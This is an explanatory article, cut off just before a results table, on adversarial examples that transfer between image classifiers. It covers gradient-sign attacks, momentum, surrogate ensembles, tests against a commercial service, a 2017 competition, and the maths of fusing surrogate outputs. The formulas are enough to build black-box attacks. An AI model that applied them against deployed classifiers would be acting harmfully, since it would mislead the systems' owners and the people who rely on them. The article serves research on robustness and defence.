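# Adversarial examples built on several surrogate models, and why they fool models the attacker has never seen

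## Adversarial examples, surrogate models and transfer

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misreads it while a person still sees the original content. To find the right alteration efficiently, an attacker needs the model's architecture and the numerical weights it acquired in training, but the owners of commercial systems usually keep both private. Attackers therefore compute the alteration on a surrogate model, which they can inspect, and submit the altered image to the victim model. The victim often misreads the image too, which researchers call transfer. Transfer becomes much more frequent when the attacker computes the alteration on several surrogates at once.

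### From pixels to a loss

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue brightness value, usually a whole number from 0 to 255. At 224 by 224 pixels that makes 150,528 numbers. An image classifier passes them through its layers and produces one raw score for every category it knows. On ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind most of this research, there are 1,000 categories. The raw scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

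$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

Here $l_i$ is the logit of category $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. Suppose a classifier with three categories gives a photograph the logits 5 for "dog", 3 for "wolf" and 1 for "cat". The probabilities are then 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the predicted label is "dog".

The loss measures how badly the prediction fits the true label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $J(x,y) = -\log p(y|x)$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label $y$ for the image $x$. In the example the loss is 0.14, and it would rise to 2.14 if a perturbation swapped the logits of "dog" and "wolf".

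Developers train a classifier by adjusting its weights to lower this loss, whereas an attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it. To choose the adjustments, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, written $\nabla_x J(x,y)$, which has one entry for every brightness value in the image. A positive entry means that brightening that value a little raises the loss, and a negative entry means that darkening it does. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the entries in one backward pass but requires access to the weights.

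The perturbation budget, epsilon ($\epsilon$), caps how much any single value may change. With a budget of 8/255, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. With 16/255 the range is 104 to 136, a shift of about 6% of the brightness scale in either direction. A value of 250 can still only rise to 255. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) kept most of its experiments to 16/255 or less because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. A recent review and benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), still uses 16/255. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) instead measured the root-mean-square change over the whole image, so its distortions can't be compared directly with a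 per-pixel cap.

### One step, many steps, and momentum

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x^{*} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$$

The original image is $x$, the adversarial example is $x^{*}$, and the sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative, and 0 if it is zero. Almost every brightness value therefore moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

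Such small shifts can have a large effect because they add up across many inputs. A linear model multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total increases by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. The effect on the output therefore grows with the number of inputs, even when the cap on each input stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable for the same reason. In their best-known demonstration, they changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph by adding a perturbation the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

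A network is only roughly linear, though, and over a large step the gradient at the starting point becomes a poor guide. Kurakin and colleagues took many small steps instead and recomputed the gradient after each. This is the iterative method, I-FGSM:

$$x^{*}_{0} = x, \qquad x^{*}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x^{*}_{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^{*}_{t},y))\}$$

The subscript $t$ is the step number and $\alpha$ is the step size, often $\epsilon/T$ for $T$ steps. The clip operation replaces any value outside the budget, or outside 0 to 255, with the nearest permitted one. PGD (projected gradient descent) is similar but starts from a random point inside the budget. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that FGSM and I-FGSM differ from ordinary projected gradient methods only in using the sign function to scale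 the gradient.

Against the surrogate itself, iteration is close to unbeatable. It transfers badly, however, and Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, set out to repair that. Their method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and follows the total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^{*}_{t},y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x^{*}_{t},y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{*}_{t+1} = x^{*}_{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

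The running total $g$ starts at zero, and the decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of it carries over from one step to the next. Dividing each new gradient by the sum of the absolute values of its entries, the $\|\cdot\|_1$ in the formula, keeps a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. With $\mu = 0$ the method reduces to I-FGSM. Transfer peaked at around $\mu = 1$, where the attack adds up all the normalised gradients so far.

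The table gives the percentage of images that each attack caused a model to misclassify. Each attack had a budget of 16 brightness steps, and the two iterative attacks ran for ten iterations.

| Source | Surrogate | Model tested | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Inception v3 | Inception v3 itself | 72.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | | Inception v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
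| | | ResNet-152 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | 49.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| | | VGG-16 | 54.6 | 36.5 | 57.9 |
| | | ViT | 11.9 | 7.5 | 14.5 |

Dong and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing it to underfitting and overfitting in training. The single step underfits because it is too crude to fool even the surrogate reliably. Plain iteration overfits because it moves the image into some peculiarity of the surrogate's decision regions that other models do not share. In their tests, I-FGSM's success on unseen models fell as the number of iterations rose, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. They also measured the angle between successive perturbations and found that momentum kept the direction steadier, which they think carries the image past those peculiarities. Steadier steps also make the total perturbation larger, and they acknowledge that this alone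 may help. In the newer benchmark, momentum's lead over the single step is only about three points on VGG-16 and on ViT, a vision transformer whose architecture is quite different from the surrogate's. Wang and colleagues nonetheless use MI-FGSM as the default base for most ensemble attacks.

### Access, aims and success

How much the attacker can learn about the victim matters more than the choice of formula. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), a report on a contest that Google Brain organised in 2017, distinguishes three situations. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's architecture and weights and can run the formulas above on it directly. In a black-box attack with probing, the attacker sends inputs to the victim and observes its outputs, which may be scores for every category or just the winning label. In a black-box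 attack without probing, the attacker must prepare the image without testing it on the victim. A pure transfer attack is of this third kind, so the victim's owner has no stream of suspicious queries to notice.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one label $y^{*}$ that the attacker has chosen. The targeted attack therefore lowers the loss for that label, $J(x,y^{*})$, by subtracting the sign term instead of adding it. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another, so Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio also targeted the label the model considered least likely, which changes a dog's label to something like "aeroplane". Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. In the 2017 contest, where entrants attacked defended classifiers they could not probe, the best untargeted entry scored 0.78 on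 a scale from 0 to 1 and the best targeted entry scored 0.40.

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that produce the wrong output the attacker wants. For a set $A$ of untargeted examples against a victim $f$,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} \mathbf{1}[f(x^{*}_i) \neq y_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the victim's label differs from the true label $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. For targeted examples the condition becomes $f(x^{*}_i) = y^{*}_i$. A victim that already misreads the clean photograph would hand the untargeted attacker a free success, so Dong and colleagues tested only on 1,000 images that all seven of their models classified correctly. Some papers print the complement. Liu and colleagues report the victim's remaining accuracy for untargeted attacks, where a low number is good for the attacker, and a "matching rate" for targeted ones, where a high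 number is.

### How transfer came to light

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named adversarial examples and found that they can transfer between networks. To test whether the smallest perturbations that fool a network depend on accidents of its training, they split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset, into two disjoint halves and trained separate networks on them. Perturbations that fooled one network every time caused an error rate of only 5.9% on a network of the same design trained on the other half, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar strength. They then enlarged the perturbations by roughly two thirds, to a standard deviation of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The error rate on the other network rose to 43%, while random noise of that strength still caused under 3%. The original perturbations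 were the smallest the search could find, so they pushed images just over one network's decision boundary. The enlarged perturbations pushed many images over the other network's boundary as well.

Goodfellow and colleagues also found that different models often make the same mistake on an adversarial example. They generated adversarial examples on a deep network trained on MNIST and gave them to a much simpler, linear classifier. Where both were wrong, the linear classifier chose the deep network's wrong label 84.6% of the time. They explained this by proposing that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble one linear classifier, so changing an image in a direction that misleads one network also misleads the others. If so, adversarial examples fill broad regions of the space of possible images, and an attacker needs only a direction that roughly agrees with the target model's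 gradient. Their evidence came from small images, and Liu and colleagues later found that the explanation does not hold for ImageNet models, whose gradients point in nearly unrelated directions.

Both papers attacked only systems that the researchers could inspect. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) attacked a system they could not inspect by training a surrogate, which the paper calls a substitute, on the victim's own outputs. The attacker starts with a handful of images, asks the victim to label them and trains the substitute on those labels. The attacker then nudges each image in the direction that most changes the substitute's output for the label the victim assigned, adds the new images to the set and queries the victim again. Each round doubles the set and places the new queries where the labels are most likely to change, so the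 substitute learns the victim's decision boundaries without the attacker ever seeing the victim's training data.

Papernot and colleagues attacked a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, starting with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. They doubled the set six times, to 6,400 images. The resulting substitute classified only 67% of real test digits correctly, yet MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples built on it. Starting from 150 MNIST images instead raised that to 84.24%. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of examples built on even simpler substitutes. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. The MetaMind results used a perturbation budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly five times 16/255. A change that large leaves a black-and-white digit legible but would be obvious in a photograph.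 The researchers had also supplied the data on which MetaMind trained its model, so they knew the model's task exactly. An attack that takes thousands of queries to imitate a classifier of ten digits would take far more for ImageNet, so Dong and colleagues looked for a method that needs none.

### The attacker's ensemble and the defender's

Trained ImageNet classifiers are free to download, so surrogates that haven't been fitted to the victim are cheaper than those that have. An attacker who collects several and computes one perturbation against all of them has a surrogate ensemble. Its members supply gradients and don't need to agree on a label. A defensive ensemble is a set of models that a defender runs side by side, averaging their outputs or taking a vote, in the hope that a perturbation that fools one member won't fool the others. Researchers call both "ensembles". They also use "ensemble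 adversarial training" to mean hardening one model by training it on adversarial examples that come partly from other models.

Goodfellow and colleagues ran an early test of whether combining models protects against adversarial examples. They trained twelve networks on MNIST and combined them into one classifier. Perturbations computed against all twelve together gave the classifier an error rate of 91.1%, and perturbations computed from just one member's gradient still gave 87.9%. The twelve networks shared a design and a training set and differed only in their random seeds, so the test provides little evidence about combinations of very different models.

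## Fooling an unseen model by fooling four others

Liu and colleagues ran the first large test of surrogate ensembles in 2016. Earlier work on transfer had mostly used digits and other small images, and nobody had studied whether a victim model would output the specific wrong label an attacker chose. Liu and colleagues hypothesized that an image that fooled several models at once would probably fool another.

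They downloaded five trained ImageNet classifiers: VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three ResNets, which differ mainly in their number of layers (50, 101 and 152). They took 100 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that all five classify correctly. For each photograph, they chose by hand a target label far in meaning from the true one, such as "window screen" for a viaduct or "hamster" for broccoli. Each classifier served in turn as the victim while they attacked the other four.

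### One surrogate against four

The targeted attack looks for an image $x^{*}$ that minimises

$$-\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{4} \alpha_i\, p_i(y^{*}|x^{*})\Big)$$

where $p_i(y^{*}|x^{*})$ is the probability that surrogate $i$ gives to the target label and every weight $\alpha_i$ is 1/4. The loss falls as the average probability of the target label rises. (An attacker can also average logits or losses, which gives different results.) In practice Liu and colleagues computed a separate update for each surrogate with Adam, a standard optimiser, and added the sum of the four to the image, 100 times over. That is close to following the gradient of the formula but not identical to it.

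They set no cap on the size of the perturbation and controlled it through the optimiser's learning rate. They measured it as a root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) on the 0–255 brightness scale, so shifting every value by 30 gives an RMSD of 30.

For each victim, the table compares the ensemble with the best of the four single surrogates. The targeted columns give the percentage of images to which the victim assigned the target label. The untargeted columns give the percentage the victim still classified correctly.

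| Victim | Targeted, best single (RMSD about 23) | Targeted, best single (about 31) | Targeted, four surrogates (about 30) | Untargeted, best single (about 23) | Untargeted, four surrogates (about 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4 | 5 | 38 | 19 | 0 |
| ResNet-101 | 2 | 2 | 43 | 13 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 2 | 46 | 17 | 2 |
| VGG-16 | 2 | 2 | 24 | 19 | 6 |
| GoogLeNet | 1 | 1 | 11 | 5 | 5 |

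Many of the targeted failures were near misses. The target label was among the victim's five highest-scoring labels for 86% to 88% of images with a ResNet as the victim, 51% with VGG-16 and 32% with GoogLeNet. Images built on a single surrogate never exceeded 11% on that measure. The attack did not fully succeed even on its own surrogates. VGG-16 gave the target label to at least 97% of the images built on it, but the other surrogates did so for only 63% to 90%, because the formula rewards a high average and does not require every surrogate to agree.

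For untargeted attacks, using several surrogates helps less than the paper's text suggests. Liu and colleagues write that single-surrogate attacks left the victim with at least 12% accuracy, but their tables contain lower figures. Examples built on VGG-16 alone cut GoogLeNet's accuracy to 5%, the same as examples built on four surrogates, though the four-surrogate examples had less distortion (an RMSD of 17.4 against 22.5).

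### How far the comparison can be trusted

In the targeted test, the ensemble's images were more distorted than the single-surrogate ones, with an RMSD of about 30 against 23, which could have explained all of the ensemble's advantage. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the single-surrogate attacks at an RMSD of about 31. The best rate rose only from 4% to 5%, so the extra distortion explains little of the advantage. The individual rates are rough because the test used only 100 images. Sampling error alone could put GoogLeNet's 11% anywhere from about 6% to 19%.

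All these perturbations are large by current standards. Today's usual budget caps the change to each value at 16 brightness steps, which also keeps the RMSD from exceeding 16. Even the untargeted ensemble images had a higher RMSD, so they exceeded that budget. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn that untargeted success at 16/255 may only show that the perturbation has damaged the picture. In their tests, the strongest of seven single-surrogate attacks fooled unseen models 71.9% of the time at 16/255 and 14.3% at 4/255.

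Liu and colleagues' experiment with random noise partly addresses this worry. Their five models remained 78% to 90% accurate under Gaussian noise with an RMSD of 19, while ensemble perturbations with an RMSD of 17 reduced the victim's accuracy to 6% or less. An optimised pattern could still do more general damage than random noise of the same size. The targeted result is better evidence, because general damage doesn't explain why a victim assigns the attacker's chosen label out of 1,000, and noise never produced the target label.

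The choice of models also helped the attacker. When the victim was a ResNet, the surrogates included two other ResNets, and the rates were 38% to 46%. The rates were lower for VGG-16 (24%) and GoogLeNet (11%), which had no surrogates from the same family. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, call an ensemble that contains models related to the victim an easy test. When they ran such a test, attacks with three different loss functions all reached average targeted rates of 84% to 88%, and clear differences appeared only once the related models were removed. The 11% and 24% are probably the better guide to what Liu and colleagues' method could do for an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's design.

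Zhao and colleagues also showed that examples built on a single surrogate can often transfer a target label, which was thought to almost never happen. They ran the attack for 300 steps, randomly resized and padded the image before each gradient computation, and raised the target's logit directly instead of using cross-entropy. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, examples built on ResNet-50 alone made DenseNet-121 give the target label 72.5% of the time, but Inception v3 only 9.4%.

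Ensembles kept their advantage under the improved method. In another test, Zhao and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 as the surrogate with four ResNets of different depths and attacked a version of VGG-16. The targeted success rate rose from 72.5% to 97.7% at a perturbation limit of 16/255, and from 46.8% to 87.0% at 8/255. This comparison is cleaner than the original one because the single surrogate and the ensemble were tested at the same limits.

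### Nearly orthogonal gradients, similar boundaries

Liu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the geometry of the five models and found two facts that seem to conflict.

They first computed each model's gradient at the clean image and took the cosine of the angle between every pair, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle. The averages ran from 0.01, between GoogLeNet and each ResNet, to 0.04, between ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. The gradients agree very little, but more than they would by chance. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in magnitude, as often negative as positive, so the average over 100 images would be close to zero.

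Such slight agreement can't explain the transfer by itself. If two models' gradients have a cosine of 0.02, a perturbation of RMSD 23 along one gradient moves the image along the other only as far as a direct perturbation of about 0.5 would. Liu and colleagues' smallest attacks, made with full access to the model they fooled, used 1.2 to 1.6. Perturbations of that size hardly transferred, since other models still classified at least 84% of the images correctly.

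The near-orthogonality of the models' gradients helps explain why an ensemble attack needs many steps. When Liu and colleagues took one large step along the ensemble's gradient, the held-out models kept 19% to 23% accuracy, compared with 0% to 6% under the iterative attack at a similar distortion. Liu and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's gradient is almost orthogonal to each member's. That overstates the problem for four orthogonal gradients of equal length, because their average has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$ with each. The average would be nearly orthogonal to some members' gradients only if one or two gradients were much longer than the rest.

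The second fact concerns decision boundaries, where a model's label changes. Liu and colleagues altered a photograph of an anemone fish in two directions, along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction at right angles to it. They mapped the label each of five models gave at every point on the resulting plane. All five recognised the fish only in a central region, and the edges of the five regions nearly coincided. For every model, the edge was much closer to the original photograph along the gradient than along the random direction, even though the gradient came from VGG-16 alone.

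This alignment would explain untargeted transfer, since a perturbation that carries the image well past one model's boundary will probably carry it past the others too. VGG-16's region also had a small hole close to the original photograph, where only that model was wrong. A small perturbation can move the image into such a hole and fool only the surrogate.

Farther from the photograph, the models gave different wrong labels, even within the ResNet family, so their similar boundaries around the correct label do not explain targeted transfer. Each model used at most 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere in the plane. A single step along a gradient therefore has little chance of reaching a chosen label, and one-step targeted attacks with four surrogates succeeded at most 1% of the time, even on the surrogates themselves. Liu and colleagues drew a second map along the direction that their iterative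 ensemble attack had found without using ResNet-101. On this map, the four surrogates' regions for the target label lined up, and ResNet-101 had a smaller region with almost the same centre. An image near the middle of the surrogates' shared region would therefore fool ResNet-101 as well.

The two facts are compatible because a gradient gives the slope at one point, while a boundary depends on how the scores change over a distance. *TRS* (2021), a paper on training ensembles whose members share fewer adversarial examples, shows that two models' boundaries can lie arbitrarily close together even when their gradients are orthogonal almost everywhere. Orthogonal gradients guarantee low transfer only if the models are also smooth, meaning their gradients change slowly as the image changes.

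Maps of the decision boundaries around one photograph are weak evidence about how five networks behave on other images. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distances from inputs to models' decision boundaries, and between those boundaries, across whole test sets of handwritten digits and malware. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the input. For one pair of neural networks, the average distance in the adversarial direction was 1.64 from the image to the boundary and 0.32 between the two boundaries. The datasets were far simpler than ImageNet, and the researchers also constructed a digit task on which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model.

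Boundary distance also can't explain why transfer between two models is stronger in one direction, because the distance is the same whichever model is the surrogate. Untargeted examples built on ResNet-152 left GoogLeNet with 11% accuracy, while those built on GoogLeNet left ResNet-152 with 39%. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) adds that transfer rates for the same two models can vary vastly depending on the choice of test images.

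Gradients may still help predict which models will be vulnerable. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found, on handwritten digits, that the more closely two models' gradients aligned, the more similar the perturbations that fooled them. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' targeted results, the ResNets had the highest gradient cosine similarities with other models and the highest transfer rates, while GoogLeNet had the lowest of both. Five models are too few to separate the effect of gradient alignment from that of the ResNets' shared architecture.

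Different models also tended to make the same mistake, as Goodfellow and colleagues had found on digits. When two models both misclassified an untargeted example built on VGG-16, they gave it the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time, out of 999 possible wrong labels. The appearance of the perturbations may partly explain this agreement. The most common wrong label for four of the five models was "jigsaw puzzle". A team in the 2017 contest described below used a quite different attack and noticed that its perturbations added jigsaw-like patterns to the images and led to the same label.

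### A commercial classifier

Liu and colleagues then tested Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service whose models and training data they did not know. Unlike Papernot and colleagues, they did not query the service to train a surrogate. They submitted the 100 originals, which Clarifai labelled correctly, and 400 adversarial examples built on either VGG-16 alone or the four models other than ResNet-152.

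Most of the untargeted examples fooled Clarifai, whichever surrogates they came from. Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the true content to 76% of the targeted examples from the ensemble and 57% of those from VGG-16. Its labels were close to the target for 18% of the targeted examples from the ensemble and 2% of those from VGG-16. It labeled a picture of rosehips, whose target was "stupa" (a Buddhist monument), as "Buddha, gold, temple, celebration, artistic".

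Clarifai does not use ImageNet's categories, so the researchers had to judge themselves which labels counted as unrelated or close. The ensemble's images were also more distorted, with an RMSD of about 31 compared with 24, and this time the researchers did not control for the difference. The extra distortion may explain some of the gap between 57% and 76%. The gap between 2% and 18% is harder to explain that way, because adding distortion had done little to help single surrogates hit a target. Later researchers tested commercial services more thoroughly.

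### The 2017 competition

Building attacks on several models became standard practice at Google Brain's contest for the 2017 NIPS conference. Kurakin and colleagues credit the ensemble strategy to Liu and colleagues. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret images, with a perturbation limit drawn at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, and then ran every defence on the altered images. An attack had 500 seconds for each batch of 100 images.

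The leading attackers who described their methods all used several models:

- TSAIL, the Tsinghua University team behind the momentum attack MI-FGSM, won both attack tracks. Its untargeted entry averaged the logits of eight models, four of them hardened by adversarial training.
- Sangxia Huang, second in both tracks, attacked seven models. In his untargeted entry he also distorted the image at random before each gradient computation.
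- FatFingers, third in the targeted track, averaged the models' losses and could leave out any model that the image already fooled.
- The team iwiwi, fourth in the untargeted track, trained a neural network to produce perturbations that fooled eight models.

One entrant compared adversarial examples built on one surrogate with examples built on several, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Examples built on Inception v3 alone made the unseen Inception v4 misclassify 42.5% of images, while examples built on seven undefended models made it misclassify 80.6%. Switching from one surrogate to seven also raised the misclassification rates of three adversarially trained models, from 11–21% to 24–41%.

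The targeted track is weaker support for Liu and colleagues than TSAIL's win suggests. TSAIL saw no transfer of target labels in its own tests, so it attacked several commonly used public models. Huang also concluded that his targeted attack did not transfer well. Some of TSAIL's and Huang's points may therefore have come from defences built on the same models they had attacked. The track also allowed much smaller distortions than Liu and colleagues used, and many of the victim models were defended.

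TSAIL also won the defence track, with a network trained to remove perturbations before classification. It classified 95.3% of all adversarial images correctly, but that average covered every attack entered, including weak ones. Against the most effective attack, its accuracy fell to 11.8%. The best worst-case accuracy of any defence was 53.6%, from an entry that ranked 24th by average accuracy.

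The contest also gave later researchers a shared set of test images. Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images of this kind, and so did Wang and colleagues, whose benchmark classes ensemble attacks as one of six main types of transfer attack.

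## Averaging logits, probabilities or losses

The attackers in the last section used the three standard fusion rules. Liu and colleagues' formula averages probabilities, TSAIL averaged logits, and FatFingers averaged losses. A surrogate's logits determine its probabilities, which determine its loss, but the choice of which to average still affects how much each surrogate influences the perturbation. In tests by two research groups, adversarial examples made by averaging logits transferred best.

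### Three objectives and their gradients

Take $K$ surrogates with weights $w_k$ that are never negative and add up to one. Surrogate $k$ has logits $l_k$ and gives category $c$ the probability $p_k(c)$. Its own cross-entropy loss for the true label $y$ is $J_k = -\log p_k(y)$. The three fused losses are

$$J_{\text{loss}} = \sum_k w_k J_k, \qquad J_{\text{prob}} = -\log \sum_k w_k\, p_k(y), \qquad J_{\text{logit}} = -\log q(y),$$

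where $q = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\sum_k w_k l_k\big)$ is the prediction that results from averaging the logits first. An untargeted attack raises the fused loss. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the target label $y^{*}$ and lowers it.

The gradients follow from the gradient of a single surrogate's loss,

$$\nabla J_k = \sum_c \big(p_k(c) - \mathbf{1}[c=y]\big)\, \nabla l_k(c),$$

where the bracketed 1 counts only for the true label. Loss fusion takes the weighted average of these gradients, $\sum_k w_k \nabla J_k$. When a surrogate is almost certain of the true label, every bracket in its sum is close to zero, so loss fusion nearly ignores it.

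For probability fusion, differentiating the logarithm divides by the average probability. Since $\nabla p_k(y) = -p_k(y)\,\nabla J_k$, the result is again a weighted average of the surrogates' gradients, with new weights:

$$\nabla J_{\text{prob}} = \sum_k \pi_k \nabla J_k, \qquad \pi_k = \frac{w_k\, p_k(y)}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j(y)}.$$

Each surrogate's weight is now proportional to the probability it gives the true label in an untargeted attack, or the target label in a targeted one. Weight therefore moves towards the surrogates that still classify the image correctly in an untargeted attack, and towards those already fooled in a targeted attack.

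Logit fusion gives

$$\nabla J_{\text{logit}} = \sum_k w_k \sum_c \big(q(c) - \mathbf{1}[c=y]\big)\, \nabla l_k(c).$$

The bracket contains the fused prediction $q$, so it is the same for every surrogate. With equal weights, raising a given logit by one unit has the same effect on the fused loss in any surrogate.

### A worked example

An invented example with two categories and two equally weighted surrogates shows the size of the difference. A surrogate's margin is its logit for the true category minus its logit for the other one. The first surrogate has a margin of 4 and gives the true category a probability of 0.982. The second has a margin of 0 and gives it 0.5. A surrogate's "pull" is how fast the fused loss rises as that surrogate's margin falls.

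The pull is $w_k(1-p_k)$ under loss fusion, $\pi_k(1-p_k)$ under probability fusion, and $w_k(1-q)$ under logit fusion, where $p_k$ is short for $p_k(y)$. The average margin is 2, so $q$ is 0.881. The last two columns show the pulls later in an untargeted attack, when the second surrogate's margin has fallen to −4 and the first's has not changed.

| Fusion rule | Start: margin 4 | Start: margin 0 | Later: margin 4 | Later: margin −4 |
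|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | 0.009 | 0.250 | 0.009 | 0.491 |
| Probabilities | 0.012 | 0.169 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Logits | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Loss fusion initially pushes 28 times as hard on the undecided surrogate as on the confident one. The ratio rises to 55 once the undecided surrogate is firmly wrong, so nearly all of the push goes to a model the attack has already fooled. Probability fusion also starts by pushing harder on the undecided surrogate, by a factor of 14, but this push weakens as that surrogate's probability for the correct class falls. Under probability fusion, the push on surrogate $k$ is proportional to $p_k(1-p_k)$, which is largest at a probability of 0.5 and close to zero near 0 and 1.

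Only the ratios within a row matter for the attacks described so far. FGSM and I-FGSM use only the sign of each gradient entry, and MI-FGSM divides the gradient by its total size, so multiplying the whole fused gradient by a positive constant does not change the attack.

In a targeted attack, probability fusion has the opposite bias. Suppose one surrogate gives the target label a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.01. Loss fusion pulls about ten times harder on the second, with 0.495 against 0.05. Probability fusion pulls about nine times harder on the first, with 0.099 against 0.011, although the first already gives the target a high probability. Logit fusion again pulls equally on both, at 0.384 each. Its pull on every surrogate fades as the fused probability of the target nears one. This can happen while one surrogate still gives the target a low probability, if the others have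 large enough margins.

Loss fusion gives confident surrogates little pull because it uses the cross-entropy loss, and a different loss can reverse this. In their untargeted attacks on single models, Liu and colleagues raised $\log(1-p_k)$ instead. The pull is then proportional to $p_k$, so averaging this loss over the two surrogates in the example would give starting pulls of 0.491 on the confident one and 0.250 on the undecided one. Under probability fusion, this change would not affect the ratios between the pulls, because any loss computed from the average probability $\sum_k w_k p_k$ gives pulls proportional to $w_k p_k(1-p_k)$.

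### The scale of the logits

Logit fusion gives every surrogate an equal pull per unit of logit, but the scale of the logits differs between networks. A surrogate's effect on the pixels is its pull multiplied by the gradient of its margin. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten would leave its labels unchanged but make its margin change ten times as fast with every pixel, so the network would have ten times its former influence relative to the others. The surrogate with the largest logits can therefore dominate an ensemble with equal weights.

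*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) offers indirect evidence that logit scale matters. It tested targeted attacks with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception v3, using three as equally weighted surrogates and the fourth as the victim. Attacks using plain cross-entropy transferred poorly. Rescaling the logits before computing the loss, using either a constant factor or the gap between the two highest logits, raised success substantially and also beat Zhao and colleagues' method of raising the target's logit directly. But rescaling also keeps the gradient from vanishing once the target's probability is high, which helps even with a single surrogate, so the results don't establish whether one surrogate had been dominating the rest.

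Attackers can also set unequal weights by hand. TSAIL's untargeted contest entry gave seven of its eight models equal weight and the eighth a quarter as much. Later methods adjust the weights during the attack, using either the surrogates' gradients or queries to the victim model.

### When the rules coincide

With a single surrogate, the three rules are the same. With several, they give the same gradient at a particular image if all the surrogates assign the same probabilities to all categories. Loss and probability fusion agree whenever the surrogates assign the same probability to the label in question, because $\pi_k$ then equals $w_k$. This is roughly true at the start of an untargeted attack, when every surrogate recognises the clean photograph with a probability near one. Logit fusion can still differ at that point. Probabilities of 0.98 and 0.9998 are almost equal, but they correspond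 to margins of 3.9 and 8.5, and under loss fusion the gradient with respect to the logits is about 100 times larger for the first surrogate than for the second.

Logit and loss fusion also give the same result when the loss is linear in the logits. Zhao and colleagues' targeted loss, for example, is the negative of the target class's logit, so averaging the logits gives the same number as averaging the losses. The two methods can differ only when the loss applies a nonlinear function, such as softmax, to the logits.

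Softmax also connects the rules in a less obvious way. Averaging logits is equivalent to taking a weighted geometric mean of the surrogates' probabilities for each category and rescaling the results to add up to one. Loss fusion uses the same geometric mean without rescaling it, so

$$J_{\text{logit}} = J_{\text{loss}} + \log \sum_c \prod_k p_k(c)^{w_k}.$$

The last term is zero when all surrogates make the same prediction and negative otherwise. An untargeted attack that raises $J_{\text{logit}}$ therefore gains more from moving all surrogates towards the same wrong labels than from making one extremely wrong while the others remain right. This might help transfer, since different models often make the same mistake on an adversarial example, but it is an inference from the formula that the comparisons below did not test.

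### Which rule transfers best

Dong and colleagues proposed logit fusion and compared it with the other two rules. They used four ImageNet models: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152. Each model in turn was the victim, with the other three as equally weighted surrogates. All attacks were untargeted, with a perturbation budget of 16 brightness steps, and the iterative ones ran for ten iterations. The table gives the percentage of images that the victim misclassified.

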